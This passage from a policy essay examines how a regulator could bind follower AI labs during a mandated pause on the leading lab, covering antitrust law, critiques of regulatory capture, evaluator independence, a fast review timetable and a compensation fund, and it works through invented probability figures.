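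The nearest American followers today, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are large, but the law will outlast the present ranking. It should prevent a pause from forcing a poorer follower to give up its business or its researchers to the leader. A simple rule would forbid A to buy B or C, or to hire away most of either firm's research staff, while the order restricts that firm.

### What the leader gains

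David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, accuses Amodei of *regulatory capture*, which means getting the government to write rules that favor one's own company. As Kahn explains the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, driving out start-ups and open-source competitors. Sacks also thinks a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

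Kahn answers that regulated industries can still be competitive. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules, although he grants that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. This is a fair reply to complaints about testing and licensing, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about a pause, because B can't escape the order by complying better.

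Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doesn't question Amodei's sincerity, but he argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that slower progress would also relieve several business problems that frontier labs face because their models have improved so fast. Albergotti (2026) raises a similar suspicion in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* and adds that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If they are right, a pause would give A time to earn money from its current model without paying for the next one.

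Thompson's argument applies to every frontier lab with good products, so B might gain from the pause in the same way, though C would probably gain less. A policy can be right even if it benefits the people who propose it, so the argument is a better reason to watch A's influence than to exempt B from the pause.

Pausing both firms helps A relative to B only when compared with pausing A alone, which would let B overtake A. Compared with no pause, B loses time and money but stays four months behind A.

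B has a weak claim to that advantage, which it would gain only because A had tested its model and the regulator had stopped A from training. Leaving B free would be unfair to A, which would lose its lead for complying with the law. B has a stronger complaint about D, which would go from eight months behind B to two without having to do anything. The regulator can't remove that unfairness without binding D too, and D has only a 12% chance of crossing within six months.

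#### Keeping the leader out of the decision

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei means what he says, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition and that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic". Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Karpf uses the embedded evaluators as his example. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be independent if Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers earn, and that many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of that. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company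 can't revoke.

These are good reasons to prefer a government order over a pause the companies run themselves, and to limit A's role in that order. A has to supply evidence about its own model, but it should have no say in which followers the regulator binds, how long the window is or where the cutoff lies. The legislature should fix the rules for all three before any trigger, when no company knows whether it will be the leader.

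The regulator should also pay the evaluators itself, enough to keep good people, and bar them from joining any frontier developer for a year or two after they leave. These measures would reduce Karpf's worry but not remove it, because the regulator would still depend on A for some technical knowledge.

### An order is not an agreement among rivals

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their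 subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an illegal deal, but an agreement between A and B to stop training for six months would be much riskier. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, *per se*, without weighing possible benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits against harm to competition. A and B could argue for the rule of reason, but they would be agreeing to withhold better products from their customers.

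A government order works differently because A and B make no agreement with each other. Each stops because the law requires it to. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when it rejected an antitrust challenge to the city's rent controls on the ground that landlords who obey a legal limit on rents have not conspired to fix them.

The plaintiffs in the 2026 suit accept much the same distinction. Huamani reports that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could escape human control if private agreements among for-profit companies govern its safety. Anyone who believes this has more reason to support an order than to oppose one.

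The companies could still lose this protection if A, B and C negotiated a list of followers among themselves and the regulator merely approved it, or if A and B privately promised to stay paused a month longer than the law required. In either case, a court might look past the order and examine the companies' own agreement. Each company should therefore give its training plans to the regulator separately, and the regulator should not pass them on.

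#### The argument over an exemption

Amodei suggested in September that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to provide one. Others opposed an exemption, including Senator Josh Hawley, who told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to it.

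The administration was suspicious too. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* quotes the administration on the request; a moat, in business, is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

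*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint safety testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, or that antitrust agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate implies, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies.

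A mandatory pause on followers requires a statute rather than an agreement among the companies, and Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

### From notice to release

Existing laws already give companies ways to dispute a prediction, but most of them assume months of argument. A pause needs a much faster procedure, with seven parts:

1. *Notice.* On the day of the trigger, the regulator sends each follower its forecast, the figures behind it and the cutoff. The restrictions start at once.
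2. *Rebuttal.* The follower has seven days to correct the figures or supply new evidence. The regulator replies within another seven, with reasons.
3. *Independent review.* A small panel with no ties to the regulator or any developer has a week to decide an appeal. It asks whether the facts are right and whether the regulator followed its published method. It can't change the cutoff.
4. *Monthly forecasts.* The regulator repeats the calculation with new evidence on the first of each month.
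5. *Release.* A follower goes free as soon as its chance of crossing before the end of the pause falls below the cutoff.
6. *Expiry.* The order lapses after two months unless the regulator renews it with a current forecast, and in any case when the pause on A ends.
7. *Cost sharing.* A fund covers part of what the follower loses.

C's timetable would look like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
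| 1 January | The regulator notifies C that its chance is 0.31, above the cutoff of 0.25. C may train up to the line, with tests at checkpoints and a cap on research computing |
| 8 January | C submits its rebuttal |
| 15 January | The regulator confirms, changes or withdraws the order |
| 22 January | The panel decides any appeal |
| 1 February | First new forecast |
| 1 March | Second new forecast; the order lapses unless the regulator renews it |
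| 1 July | The pause on A ends, and so does any order on C |

#### Evidence that would release C

C only has to lower its chance from 0.31 to below 0.25, which it could do in several ways. It doesn't have to prove that it is harmless.

C could show that it is slower than the regulator thinks. If a supplier has postponed a chip delivery, moving C's expected arrival from eight months to nine, C's chance falls to 0.23. The supplier can confirm the new date, so C could settle this within the first week.

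C could also make the forecast more precise by opening its training records, since the regulator's standard deviation of four months partly reflects what it doesn't know about C. If the standard deviation then falls to two and a half months, C's chance drops to 0.21, even though its expected arrival is still eight months away.

The training schedule might be better evidence than either. Suppose only one of C's runs will finish before July, and evaluators give the resulting model a 15% chance of crossing, even with all the further training C could give it. The regulator should use 0.15 and release C. Alternatively, C could offer to postpone a doubtful run until July. If evaluators can verify the delay, the regulator has little reason to restrict anything else.

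Low public benchmark scores should count for much less, and a good safety record should not count at all at this stage.

#### What changes each month

If C's rebuttal fails, the regulator may still release C fairly soon on the basis of a monthly forecast. Each month, the regulator should ask whether C would cross before the pause ends if it were released that day. That becomes less likely over time, because C has less time left each month and the restrictions have delayed its work.

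The table gives C's chance using the invented figures, with the standard deviation kept at four months. In the middle column, C makes no progress while bound. In the last column, it works at half speed. Under the square-root relation, this means the order leaves C a quarter of its usual computing power for capabilities work.

| Date of forecast | If C's progress has stopped | If C works at half speed |
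|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 February | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1 March | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 1 April | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The order on C would end on 1 February if it had stopped C's progress completely, and on 1 March if it had halved C's speed. It would therefore last one or two months, not six, which answers much of C's complaint. A stricter order can also be shorter, and C might prefer a one-month halt to two months at half speed.

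The figures depend on the restrictions slowing C down. If C's researchers make most of their usual progress on small models during the pause, C's chance will fall much more slowly, and the regulator should measure that progress before releasing C.

A firm's release can't be final. Suppose C works at half speed until 1 March, then at full speed, and on 1 June the regulator extends the pause on A until November. C's chance of crossing before the new end date would be about 0.6, so the regulator would have to bind it again. C should know when it is released that this could happen, because otherwise it may commit money to a run it can't finish.

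The same rule could release B before A. If B's progress stopped completely, its chance would fall below 0.25 in the first days of May, with just under two months of the pause left. B would then finish the pause about two months behind A instead of four. A would dislike this but would still be better off than if the pause had never bound B.

The regulator also has to consider the combined risk of its releases. If it freed C on 1 March with a 0.23 chance of crossing before July, and B in May with a 0.25 chance, the chance that at least one of them would cross by then would be about 0.42, assuming their results were independent. If that is too high, the regulator could hold B longer, but the law would have to set this stricter test in advance.

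#### When a safeguard takes too long

A company's lawyers will ask for more time at every step, often with good reason. But if the order took effect only after the review, B would keep training throughout. If tests on 1 January showed that neither B nor C had crossed, B would have a 5% chance of crossing during a three-week review, and C a 1% chance. During a three-month review, the chances would be 31% for B and 8% for C. If B did cross, the pause would be pointless before anyone had decided whether to bind B.

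Starting the restrictions on the first day protects the pause, but a slow review then harms the follower, which gains very little from winning its appeal in June. If C had to wait three months for a decision and the regulator made no monthly forecasts, C would remain bound until 1 April, a month or two longer than necessary.

Three weeks is a short time to resolve a dispute over technical evidence, and it is realistic only if the parties can start from measurements made before the trigger. Courts could hear a fuller challenge later, while the order stayed in force, and decide whether C deserved more money.

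### Paying the firms that stop

American law may not require the government to compensate companies for a pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Fairness is a better argument for paying, because the public benefits from the pause while a few companies bear most of the cost.

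Because nobody can identify the wrongly bound firms afterwards, the fund could pay each follower in proportion to the chance that the regulator was wrong to bind it. C had a 69% chance of not crossing when the regulator bound it. If two months of restrictions cost C $100 million in idle chips and wages, after subtracting any rent it earned from the chips, the fund would pay it $69 million. B had a 75% chance of crossing, so it would get $25 million for the same loss.

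The fund should cover documented costs but not lost profits. A follower could claim almost any profit from a model it never trained, and the public has no reason to pay for lost sales of a model the law was meant to prevent. The regulator should also base the payment on its own forecast, because otherwise C would have another reason to look weak.

A is an obvious candidate to pay, since it has the most revenue and keeps its lead. But making A pay B and C after every trigger would give it one more reason to hide a dangerous result. All frontier developers could instead pay into the fund every year, in proportion to their AI revenue, whether or not anyone had crossed a threshold. A would still pay the most, but reporting a result would not increase what it owed.

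Compensation moves the cost of a mistake from C to the fund but does not reduce it. The regulator should therefore keep the same cutoff whether or not it can compensate C.
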